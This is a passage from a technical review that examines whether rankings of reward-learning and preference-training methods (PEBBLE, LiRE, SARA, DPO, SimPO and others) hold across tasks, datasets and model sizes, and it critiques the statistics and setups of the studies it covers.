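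Choi and colleagues tested the formula change and the ranked lists separately, and found that their value depended heavily on the task. In a task where the arm sweeps a block into a hole, MR succeeded 25% of the time. Changing the formula raised this to 50%, and adding ranked lists brought no further gain. In a button task with a wall in the way, success was 8% with only the formula changed, 1% with only ranked lists, and 79% with both.

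Training length also mattered. On the plain button task, ranked lists with the ordinary formula succeeded 13% of the time when the reward model trained for 300 passes through the data and 68% when it trained for 5,000. A comparison at 300 passes would have made ranked lists look ineffective when they only needed longer training.

For the same task and number of comparisons, changing the recorded behaviour could also change the winner, much as changing the source of the demonstrations did in Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments. On a box-closing task, LiRE led with 52% and DPPO scored 10% when the recordings came from learning agents. When the recordings mixed expert, random and half-random behaviour, DPPO led with 41% and LiRE scored 25%. On a sweeping task, OPRL fell from first place with 94% to fifth with 30%.

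### Locomotion and manipulation in other studies

In 2021, Lee and colleagues set out to compare locomotion with manipulation, using two tasks from each. The locomotion tasks were Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, in which a four-legged body walks, and the manipulation tasks were Button Press and Sweep Into, in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. The team ran PEBBLE and PrefPPO ten times per setting with each of six simulated teachers.

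PEBBLE leads on most of these tasks, so the ranking largely carries over, but with only two methods it consists of a single pairwise order. The feedback also differed between the families, not just the tasks. PEBBLE received at most 2,000 comparisons in locomotion and up to 20,000 in manipulation, and its clips were twice as long in locomotion.

The effect of individual design choices is more informative. Lee and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which pairs to show the teacher, though only on Quadruped-walk:

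- **Uncertainty.** Asking about pairs on which the reward models disagreed, or about which a single model was unsure, worked best. The teacher declared more of these pairs equal, and they still taught the agent more.
- **Coverage.** Choosing pairs to represent as many different kinds of behaviour as possible did no better than choosing at random, and it took longer.

Asking about uncertain pairs doesn't help on every task. When Choi and colleagues added OPRL's version of this method to LiRE, it helped on two manipulation tasks but hurt on the plain button task, possibly because it kept selecting similar clips that were hard to tell apart. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had also found that it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

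Lee and colleagues varied when they asked the teacher questions on all four tasks, asking more early, more late or at a steady rate. Neither uneven schedule brought a large gain on most of the tasks. On Quadruped-walk, one of the harder tasks, teachers who could declare a tie or skip a pair were more useful than the teacher who was always right. The researchers concluded that the effects of design choices vary with the task.

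Later studies include more methods. Choi and colleagues also tested three of their methods on locomotion, all with the simpler preference formula. On average, LiRE came first, SeqRank second and MR third, the same order as on the eight manipulation tasks. This match is only weak evidence that rankings carry over, because three methods have only six possible orders and SeqRank and MR were nearly level on two of the three locomotion tasks.

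Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) offer a somewhat better test in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, with four methods, eight seeds and human labels for both families. Their method, SARA, learns one summary of all the preferred clips and rewards the agent for behaving like it. They compared it with PT, DPPO, and a version of PT (here called PT-drop) that discards the labels it fits worst at each step of training. They used four locomotion datasets and two of a robot arm working in a kitchen. They also flipped some of the labels to imitate careless annotators.

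| Labels flipped | Order in locomotion | Order in the kitchen | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SARA, PT, PT-drop, DPPO | SARA, PT-drop, PT, DPPO | 0.8 |
| 10% | SARA, PT, PT-drop, DPPO | SARA, PT, PT-drop, DPPO | 1.0 |
| 20% | SARA, PT-drop, PT, DPPO | SARA, PT, PT-drop, DPPO | 0.8 |
| 40% | SARA, PT-drop, PT, DPPO | PT-drop, PT, SARA, DPPO | 0.4 |

These correlations are much higher than most of those from Yuan and colleagues' table, but they are easy to over-read because the researchers' own method usually comes first and DPPO always comes last. In the first three rows, only the order of PT and PT-drop is uncertain. Across all four rows, those two methods kept their order between the families twice and reversed it twice. The PrefMoE comparison showed the same pattern. A new method ranked first everywhere, and only the order of older, nearly level methods was uncertain.

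DPPO came last, and it was also near the bottom on most of Choi and colleagues' tasks. Weak methods seem to stay weak across families more reliably than good methods keep their exact order. But with unflipped labels, DPPO came first of the four methods on one locomotion dataset, scoring 108 to SARA's 80. That dataset contains a lot of expert behaviour, as did the box-closing recordings on which DPPO beat LiRE. However, DPPO came last on a sweeping task with the same kind of recordings, so expert data can't fully explain its better results.

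Rajaram and colleagues left out the AntMaze navigation tasks because DPPO's developers had reported a critical bug in them. These are the only navigation tasks in Yuan and colleagues' table. If the bug affected Yuan and colleagues' runs, the navigation column is less trustworthy than the other two.

### From robots to simple Atari games

Tasks differ more in studies that cover both continuous control, where the agent sets forces on joints, and discrete control, where it picks from a short list of buttons. Lee and colleagues describe the tasks in DERAIL, a 2020 benchmark for reward and imitation learning, as simple diagnostic ones.

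Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They tested formulas that turn the discriminator's estimate D into a reward, including the three described earlier, with 16 seeds each. The continuous tasks use five simulated robots, and the discrete tasks come from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In the main comparison, they changed only the formula.

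The two best formulas on the robots were ln D − ln(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, and, slightly behind it, −ln(1 − D), which is always positive. Their order reversed on the games, where ln D − ln(1 − D) did poorly. So did ln D, which is always negative. A fourth formula, which imposes steeply growing penalties, did poorly on both the robots and the games.

Chirra and colleagues suspect the incentive described earlier, that mostly negative rewards encourage an agent to end the game early. Agents couldn't do this on the robot tasks, because every episode ran for exactly 1,000 steps. The researchers didn't fix the length of the games because doing so made performance much worse. The families therefore differ in their termination rule as well as in their actions, and the termination rule probably reversed the order. A robot task in which falling over ends the episode might well produce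 the same ranking as the games. This explanation fits the middle view, and it agrees with what Orsini and colleagues found about positive rewards on robot tasks that can end early.

The same study contains a striking case of a choice that did carry over. Chirra and colleagues had a language model invent new formulas, by combining and altering the known ones, and judged about 200 candidates on a single MinAtar game, Space Invaders. With x as ln D − ln(1 − D), the winner was

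reward = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

which always lies between 0 and 1 and is almost 0 for behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's. On the two other games it clearly beat all four older formulas. On the robots, it beat them on most summary measures, although its median was slightly below that of the best older formula. A formula selected on one discrete game was thus at least competitive on continuous control, which is what someone choosing a method from a benchmark hopes for.

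Even the winning formula's advantage depended on how the discriminator was regularised. Chirra and colleagues compared it with −ln(1 − D) on the three games under five regularisation settings, and it scored higher in three. With no regularisation, −ln(1 − D) averaged 0.85 and the new formula 0.80, on a scale where the expert scores 1.

### Equal data and equal architecture

A ranking of published methods can partly reflect differences in the data and networks their developers used. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) removed those differences for one type of reward model. These models take a camera image and a description of the goal, such as "open the drawer", and give a higher reward the more closely the two match. Developers had trained them with increasingly elaborate objectives, but on different video collections and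 starting from different networks.

Roy and colleagues trained the same pretrained network with each of six objectives on the same 132 expert demonstrations from Meta-World, then tested the resulting networks on three held-out tasks. One objective was a plain triplet loss, included as a minimal baseline. It takes two images from a demonstration and moves the later one closer to the goal description than the earlier one.

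Each method had to pick which of two moments had the higher true reward, where guessing gets 50%. The triplet loss was right 68.9% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% and 52.1% for simplified versions of two established methods, R3M and LIV. Its lead over R3M was small, and the two tied at 65.0% on opening a door when the model combined all three camera views. Much of the apparent progress in these reward models may therefore have come from better data and networks, as Roy and colleagues suggest, and someone who adopted a newer objective because of its published results might gain nothing from it.

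With everything else equal, the order of the objectives was also quite stable. For each pair of the three tasks, rho between the six objectives' accuracies (again with all three views combined) is about 0.9, far above the average of 0.41 for Choi and colleagues' methods on the same benchmark. Easy comparisons explain part of this, since on every task the three objectives that rank images by their order in time all beat the three that include a more complicated value-based term. All three tasks are also manipulation tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the order would hold in another family. Roy and colleagues measured only how accurately the models judge behaviour and didn't train any agents with them.

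## Benchmarks on which the learned reward hardly matters

Comparing reward learners by the policies they produce makes sense only if a better reward leads to a better policy. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), which introduced OPRL, found that this link is weak or missing on several popular offline datasets in D4RL, the collection of recorded data that also supplied Yuan and colleagues' locomotion datasets. Shin, Dragan and Brown trained policies with the true reward and with two replacements that carry no information about which steps were good: the dataset's average reward at every step, and zero at every step.

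The underlying algorithm was advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to a higher total reward than expected. These are average returns over three seeds, with a policy that acts at random for comparison.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
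| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

("Medium" locomotion data come from a policy of middling skill, and "medium-replay" data from many different policies.)

The maze datasets record a ball rolling between random points, so copying them doesn't take the ball to a particular goal. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, training with an uninformative reward works about as well as training with the true one. Shin and colleagues kept only tasks where the true reward's lead over the best uninformative reward was at least about 20% of its lead over the worst. Five of 17 tasks qualified, and only one of the ten HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets did, narrowly.

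AWR's weighting formula explains much of this. AWR weights each recorded action by exp((R − V)/β), where R is the total reward that followed, V is the expected total and β is a constant. If all rewards are zero, R and V are both zero, every weight is exp(0) = 1, and AWR becomes behavioural cloning. A constant positive reward favours long episodes, like the always-positive reward in imitation learning, and on Hopper that means staying upright. This may be why the constant reward beat the true reward on four of the five Hopper datasets.

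Some of the gaps are small because the backbone does badly with any reward. On HalfCheetah data from an expert, AWR scored only 468 even with the true reward, far below the 4,096 it reached with medium data.

### Good behaviour from a reversed reward

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested rewards of zero, random rewards between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign flipped, which penalises what the robot should do. They trained about 16,000 agents with five backbones, including IQL, CQL and ATAC, an algorithm designed to be pessimistic about actions missing from the data. The scores below are averages over ten seeds, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

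| Dataset | Backbone | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium | IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Walker2D, medium | ATAC | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2D, medium | CQL | 81.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

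The medium Hopper recordings themselves average 44.3, and behavioural cloning scores 53.3, so ATAC was doing much more than copying.

The collapse in the CQL row probably reflects an edit to the data rather than a need for the right reward. When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2D, they also deleted the final step of every fall from the data. That deletion is enough to explain the collapse, since CQL scored only 2.1 on Walker2D with the same deletion and the *true* reward. ATAC still scored 86.4 under the same conditions.

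The wrong-reward scores are also somewhat inflated. The researchers tuned one or two settings separately for each kind of reward and picked the values that earned the most true reward, which someone who had only the wrong reward couldn't do.

### How pessimism takes over from the reward

If an offline learner overestimated the rewards of actions missing from its data, it would learn to choose those actions and never correct the error. Most offline algorithms therefore treat unfamiliar actions as bad. Li and colleagues call the result a survival instinct, meaning that the agent favours behaviour that keeps it within the recorded data for a long time.

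Suppose every step has a reward of −1, and the learner discounts each later step by 1%. Continuing forever is then worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so an agent that could experiment would soon learn to fall over, as with the always-negative imitation reward. But suppose the learner assigns a value of −200 to running out of data. A path on which the recordings stop after ten steps is then worth about −191, with −10 from the steps themselves and −181 from running out of data. Continuing forever within the data is still worth −100, so the learner prefers it by a wide margin even though every step is penalized.

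Whether staying close to the recorded data also leads to good behavior depends on how people collected the data. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so the long ones show a robot that keeps hopping, and in the medium dataset the score is almost proportional to episode length. The recorded episodes average 457 steps. ATAC stayed up for 999.7 of a possible 1,000 steps with zero rewards and 808 with the true reward, which explains how it could score higher with zero rewards.

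HalfCheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so episode length doesn't indicate which behavior is better. The medium-expert dataset contains both mediocre and excellent running, and an agent can stay within the data by doing either. Only the reward distinguishes the two, and ATAC's score roughly halved when that reward was wrong.

Li and colleagues proved that a learner with wrong labels still gets close to the best policy under these conditions:

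- The data cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough. Its policy must remain nearly the best available even if everything outside the data carries a large penalty.
- The data have a "positive bias". Any policy that stays almost entirely within the data and nearly maximises the wrong reward must also do well on the true one.

There are also technical conditions, such as that the labels must be bounded and that a tiny chance of leaving the data must not allow a big gain in the wrong reward. With enough data, the policy also rarely goes outside what the recordings cover.

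The proof depends mostly on the positive-bias condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The condition holds if the best policy generated all the data, because then the only way to stay within the data is to act like that policy. It can also hold for poor data if bad episodes were cut short. The proof does not cover how hard it is to find a policy that stays within the data, so the experiments are better evidence that the conclusion holds in practice.

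### What this does to rank correlations

If the reward hardly affects the policy, differences between reward learners shrink while the noise stays the same. Suppose reward learners' scores would have a standard deviation of 10 points on a fully sensitive task, but only 5% of that spread, or 0.5 points, remains on this one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points after averaging over seeds, reliability is 0.25/(0.25 + 9), or about 0.03. By the attenuation formula, the correlation between two such benchmarks would be only about 0.03 even if the true orders were identical. A low correlation between such benchmarks is therefore not evidence that good reward learning fails to transfer.

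High correlations can also mislead. With every reward set to zero, the five backbones that Li and colleagues tested rank similarly on the medium Hopper and Walker2D datasets, with a rho of 0.8 (calculated from their table). The rho is 0.7 with random rewards and 0.1 with negated rewards. Five backbones are too few to establish much, but rankings can clearly agree without any reward learning. If each reward learner in a study came with its own backbone, a rho of 0.8 might only reflect how those backbones handle missing data.

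For example, Shin and colleagues compared five ways to choose which clips to show the judge. One picks pairs of clips at random, and the other four pick pairs about which the reward model is uncertain. The table shows their scores next to those of the uninformative rewards, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100.

| Dataset | Five learned rewards | Constant reward | Zero reward |
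|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 89 to 94 | 104 | 83 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 94 to 103 | 97 | 95 |
| Medium maze | 44 to 86 | −16 | −11 |

On Hopper, all five learned rewards did worse than a constant reward, so their ranking there is a poor basis for choosing a query strategy. That ranking has a rho of 0.6 with the HalfCheetah ranking, but this is weak evidence of transfer because unrelated rankings of five items agree at least that well about one time in six.

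The method ranking on HalfCheetah, where the learned reward hardly matters, still correlates with the ranking in the medium maze, where it clearly does (rho = 0.9). This may be luck, since it is one pair among many and each score averages only three seeds. But low sensitivity to the reward shrinks the gaps between methods and doesn't necessarily change their order, so many more seeds might reveal a real ranking on such a dataset.

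### The check to run first

Before ranking any reward learners, a study should train its backbone on each task with true, zero, random and negated rewards. It should keep only the tasks where training with the true reward does well and beats the best wrong reward by clearly more than the noise. The four runs should differ only in their reward, with the same settings and treatment of episode endings. If they differ in other ways, the check may measure something else, as it did for CQL on Walker2D.

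Whether the reward matters on a dataset should be checked separately for each backbone. In experiments by Shin and colleagues on HalfCheetah medium-replay, replacing the true reward with zeros lowered AWR's return from 4,138 to 3,830 and CQL's from 5,603 to −512. The dataset is therefore nearly useless for comparing reward learners when AWR trains the policy, but it may be perfectly good when CQL does.

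The results of the check also belong in the published table. Li and colleagues propose summarizing them in one number, the best possible score divided by the difference between it and the worst of the three wrong-reward scores. When this number is higher, a good score is weaker evidence about the reward. With 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's number is 100/8.5 = 11.8 on medium Hopper and 100/59 = 1.7 on HalfCheetah medium-expert.

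Even where the learned reward matters, the ranking of methods can depend on the backbone. The medium maze passes comfortably with both AWR and CQL, but the rankings of the five query strategies under the two correlate at a rho of only 0.1.

Practice has been slow to change. Choi and colleagues, who built new datasets because of this problem, wrote in 2024 that most papers on offline preference learning had used D4RL. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024), *LEASE* (2024), *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) all compare methods on its data. The 2026 PrefMoE comparison also uses Uni-RLHF's locomotion data. It is unclear how many such papers include the full check.

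*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports more stable performance from simple MLP reward models than from transformers, whereas transformers won most of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons with crowd labels. This disagreement could reflect a real difference between the two set-ups, but without a zero-reward score for each dataset, it's hard to rule out that the reward model barely mattered.

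Some newer work does better. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports scores with the true reward and with zero reward for every task, which is half of the check and probably the more useful half. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) moved most of their evaluation to the DeepMind Control Suite, explicitly to avoid the survival instinct. Their data come from agents that explored without reward, so the recorded behavior is varied and mostly poor.

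Rankings carried over fairly well there. The task scores give rank correlations (rho) of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 between the order of the five older preference methods on a navigation domain and their order on each of three simulated robots. However, two of the five methods could choose their own comparisons, and they came first and second in three of the four domains.

Changing the dataset does not replace the check against a zero reward. On the Walker robot, the five older methods all averaged between 233 and 254, while Yang and colleagues' new method reached 763. If a zero reward also scored about 240, the ranking of the older five would be weak evidence of how good their learned rewards are.

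### When insensitivity is useful

Robustness to a bad reward is arguably a virtue. Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data have a helpful bias. They deleted all unsafe steps from safety benchmarks and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The agents mostly kept their safety costs low and performed comparably to specialised methods, except on tasks that involved driving in circles.

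For someone who has good recordings and wants more of the same behaviour, a simple reward learner will probably do, and effort is better spent on the data and the backbone. A ranking on D4RL locomotion can still help that person choose a complete bundle, but it shouldn't count as evidence about the reward learner in that bundle.

People often use preferences to teach behavior that the recordings don't show. Shin and colleagues used recordings of a ball rolling between random points in an open space to teach the ball counter-clockwise laps, a "Z" shape and several other patterns. No recording contained a complete lap. In another test, a pole on a cart stayed balanced and in view for 23 of 200 steps in the random recordings, and for 111 after learning from preferences. They also used those recordings to teach the pole to spin in either direction. A zero reward is the same for all of these goals,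 so comparisons on such tasks do test the reward learner.

The survival instinct can also work against the user. Li and colleagues warn that if the recordings favour behaviour that people don't want, offline learning may reproduce it even with the right reward, and that relabelling the data won't easily fix this.

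## Preference-training algorithms for language models across tasks and model sizes

Many of the algorithms that train chatbots on preferences have no separate reward model, so researchers can't swap in a zero reward as they can in offline control. They compare whole algorithms instead. Six approaches come up in most comparisons:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce good example answers token by token (a token is a word or part of one). It needs no comparisons, and most of the other methods start from a model that has already had it.
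- **DPO** raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model called the reference.
- **IPO** uses the same measure but aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents it as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit when one answer always wins.
- **KTO** learns from single answers labelled good or bad.
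- **SimPO** drops the reference and compares the average log-probability per token.
- **Online reinforcement learning** has the model write new answers during training and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. PPO is the older standard. GRPO judges each answer against others written for the same prompt.

### The DPO and SimPO losses

Let W be the preferred answer and L the rejected one. The model in training gives them probabilities p(W) and p(L), the reference gives them p₀(W) and p₀(L), and |W| and |L| are their lengths in tokens. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula again, the losses are

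DPO: −ln σ( β × [ln(p(W)/p₀(W)) − ln(p(L)/p₀(L))] )

SimPO: −ln σ( β × [(ln p(W))/|W| − (ln p(L))/|L|] − γ )

Here β sets how sharply the loss changes with the difference in brackets, and γ is SimPO's target margin for the preferred answer over the rejected one.

Suppose W has 100 tokens and ln p(W) = −100, while L has 50 tokens and ln p(L) = −40. Before training, p equals p₀, so DPO's bracket is 0, as it is for every pair. SimPO's bracket is −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2, so by SimPO's measure the model wrongly ranks L above W. If training raises ln p(W) to −95 and ln p(L) stays the same, DPO's bracket rises to 5, but SimPO's rises only to −0.15.

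So DPO only trains the model to favor W more than it did at the start, while SimPO trains it to prefer W outright. SimPO also has no reference to keep it near the starting model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that this exposes SimPO to overfitting, so it can never safely be trained to convergence. The ranking of the two methods may well depend on how good the starting model is and how far training can move it.

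### One test, four model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using one codebase for every algorithm. The main test was GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions in school-level mathematics. The table gives the percentage answered correctly. SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
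|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

Two further online methods did worse than SGRPO at both sizes where Li tried them, and one of them failed completely.

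Five methods have scores at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At the larger size, SFT falls from first to last, SimPO rises from last to first, DPO moves up two places, and IPO and KTO each drop one. The squared rank differences sum to 38, so rho is 1 − (6 × 38)/(5 × 24) = −0.9. Of the ten pairs of methods, only IPO and KTO keep their order. Choosing SFT because it was best at 1.5 billion would mean scoring 9.4 points below SimPO at 7 billion.

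With only five methods, a rho of −0.9 falls just short of significance. The gap between SimPO and SFT at 7 billion parameters is about six standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to luck in the choice of questions. The order was fairly stable among the smaller models. The rankings at 0.5 and 1.5 billion have a rho of 0.67, and the four methods that Li ran at 3 billion rank exactly as they did at 1.5 billion. The ranking therefore clearly changed between 3 and 7 billion, but model size may not be the reason.

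### What else changed at 7 billion

Li trained all the weights of models with up to 3 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter models, Li used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. To check whether this difference affected the ranking, Li repeated SFT, DPO and SimPO with LoRA at 3 billion parameters and got the same order.

That check is weaker than it looks, because the scores at 3 billion parameters mostly measure formatting. Li's main scoring rule accepts an answer only in the expected format, and the starting model scores 10.7% under it. The same model scores 62.9% under a more flexible rule that looks for the number elsewhere in the response. All three methods lowered that flexible score, to between 40.6% and 44.3%, so the experiment is a poor guide to whether LoRA changes which method helps most.

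Formatting affects the result at 7 billion too.

| Method at 7 billion | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

Under the flexible rule, SimPO comes fourth, and the rank correlation (rho) between the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter models weakens from −0.9 to −0.3. SimPO may still have won, though. A strict match is presumably a right answer, so SimPO solved at least about 85.8% of the problems, and the flexible rule probably extracted the wrong number from some of its responses. Taking the higher of each method's two scores restores the published order, but SimPO then leads DPO by less than a point and SFT by 5.5 points.

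The 7-billion-parameter runs also effectively used only one seed per method. Li discovered that a software fault had fed the data to the model in the same order every time, so runs with different seeds were identical. After fixing it, Li retrained the five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three real seeds. The ranking stayed the same, but SimPO's score dropped from 43.4 to an average of 38.7. At 3 billion, two DPO runs differed by four points. Nobody reran the 7-billion models, and SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at that size could easily be noise.

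The methods also used different training data. SFT trained on GSM8K's own worked solutions, while the preference methods trained on pairs of model-written answers. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solves three quarters of the problems may gain little from copying the official solutions, whatever the loss function.

### SimPO's settings

My biggest doubt about this study is its choice of β for SimPO, which would be hard to question from the results alone. Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. *SimPO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, searched β from 2.0 to 2.5, and *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) recommends 1.0 to 1.5.

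This matters because SimPO trains on each pair with a strength proportional to σ(γ − β × m), where m is the difference in average log-probability per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair that the model has slightly wrong (m = −0.2) gets a weight of 0.80 and one it has comfortably right (m = 1.5) gets 0.12, so training concentrates on the mistakes. With Li's settings, the two weights are 0.63 and 0.59, so SimPO trains almost as strongly on pairs the model already has right, and it has no reference model to limit how far the model drifts. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses this filtering effect in general and concludes that it makes SimPO highly sensitive to β.

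This could explain why SimPO did so badly in the small models. It could also explain the recovery at 7 billion parameters, if LoRA limited the damage, but SimPO did just as badly with LoRA at 3 billion. Testing this explanation would require a rerun with a sensible β.

### From GSM8K to other tests

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. Among the five methods with scores on both tests, the order on GSM8K was SGRPO, SFT, KTO, DPO, SimPO, and the order on MATH was SFT, SimPO, KTO, SGRPO, DPO. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is exactly 0.

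The best method on MATH scored 27.04% and the worst 26.50%, a spread of 0.54 points. With 5,000 problems and about 27% correct, the standard error of one score is √(0.27 × 0.73/5,000), or 0.63 points. Comparing methods on the same problems cancels some of this error, but the spread is so small that the ranking is still mostly noise.

Six methods' average scores on three general tests of science questions and common sense had a rank correlation (rho) of 0.6 with their GSM8K scores. The averages again spanned only 0.47 points, and no method differed by more than 0.29 points from the starting model before preference training. At 7 billion parameters, rho between GSM8K and the general tests was −0.5 (calculated from Li's tables), with a spread of 0.71 points. None of these correlations is good evidence for or against transfer.

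Li trained models only on GSM8K and then gave the same models other tests. The results show that training on school mathematics barely affected performance on those tests. A person choosing a method would want to know whether SGRPO would still win if every method were trained on competition problems, which is unknown.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Researchers have published many modifications of DPO, usually reporting an improvement. Li compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. Because each of the 19 comparisons could produce a false positive, Li required a p-value below 0.05/19 = 0.0026.

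No variant was significantly better than DPO. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference learning in one step, came closest, with 53.9% against DPO's 49.8% (p = 0.013). Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

Li concludes that changing the loss improves scores by about one point and that plain DPO is safe to use. The first claim is stronger than the data allow. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between seeds, so the difference between DPO and an equally variable method has a standard error of 2.27 × √(2/5) = 1.4 points. Such a method would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the threshold, so the experiment could not have detected most improvements that matter in practice.

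Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods had identical final losses across all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy table in which every method varies. Although Li writes that each variant ran with its published default settings, SimPO's result here nearly matches the one from the main comparison with β = 0.1. The advice to start with plain DPO is still reasonable, but this experiment shows only that there was no clear winner, not that the variants are equivalent.

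### What happens when every method is tuned

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did the tuning that Li's study lacks. They trained models with eight losses from the same SFT starting point and searched over β and the learning rate for each loss. Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning they raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately.

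Their mathematics experiments also used Qwen 2.5, at 7 and 14 billion parameters. The rankings of the eight losses by average score over six tests correlate between the two sizes with a rho of 0.76 (calculated from the published tables), just above the threshold for significance. DPO came first at both sizes. The range of sizes is narrower than Li's and starts where Li's stops, so this correlation doesn't contradict a change in ranking between 3 and 7 billion. The results at 7 billion do conflict with Li's, however. SimPO came last of the eight on GSM8K, with 78.9% against 83.0% for DPO. The best β for SimPO was 20, which is 200 times Li's value.

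*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) supports the same conclusion. On an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO averaged 63.4 over eleven tests and a tuned SimPO averaged 62.4. DPO led by 1.6 points on GSM8K, while SimPO scored higher on four other tests, including both coding tests. A tuned SimPO therefore seems slightly worse than DPO on average. It did not fail badly, as Li saw in small models, or come first, as it did at 7 billion parameters.

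Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained models on general instructions with the same eight losses, so the methods can be compared across tasks with each one retrained for the task. The table shows results for the four pairwise losses on the mathematics tests and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests for which a language model judges the answers.

| Loss | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) |
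|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | 29.7 |
| IPO | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| DPO | 19.0 | 30.2 |

The ranking of the four losses on mathematics is the exact reverse of their ranking on ArenaHard. But four losses are too few to prove much, the ArenaHard scores have margins of error of nearly two points, and the model family changed along with the task. So I would not conclude that a good loss for chat is a bad one for mathematics. Still, choosing among these four by ArenaHard rank would not have helped on mathematics.

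The distinction between pairwise and pointwise losses carried over better. On ArenaHard, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones with both Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In mathematics, the two groups were about level at 7 billion parameters, and the pairwise losses were ahead at 14 billion. On an easy summarising task, seven of the eight losses won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, with no clear difference between them.

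Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity by continuing to adjust the likelihoods of answers that are already in the right order. On easy tasks the model has enough capacity anyway, and on very hard ones neither kind of loss works well, so the choice of loss should matter only for tasks of intermediate difficulty. A small artificial experiment gave some support for this. If they are right, the difficulty of a task relative to the model predicts *whether* the choice of loss matters, which is the kind of measurable feature that the middle view requires.

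The order of methods can also change between model families of similar size. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives scores for several such families on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded out of ten. Rho between the rankings on Llama 3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion) is −0.63 for the eight preference methods left after excluding SFT and the paper's own two methods. ORPO is last on Llama and first on Mistral, while KTO drops from joint second, at 9.1, to the lowest score, 7.9. Many of the other gaps are only a tenth of a point, and with eight methods the correlation is not statistically significant. Still, it is probably worth rechecking the best method for one 8-billion model before using it on another.

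### Seventeen algorithms on two tasks

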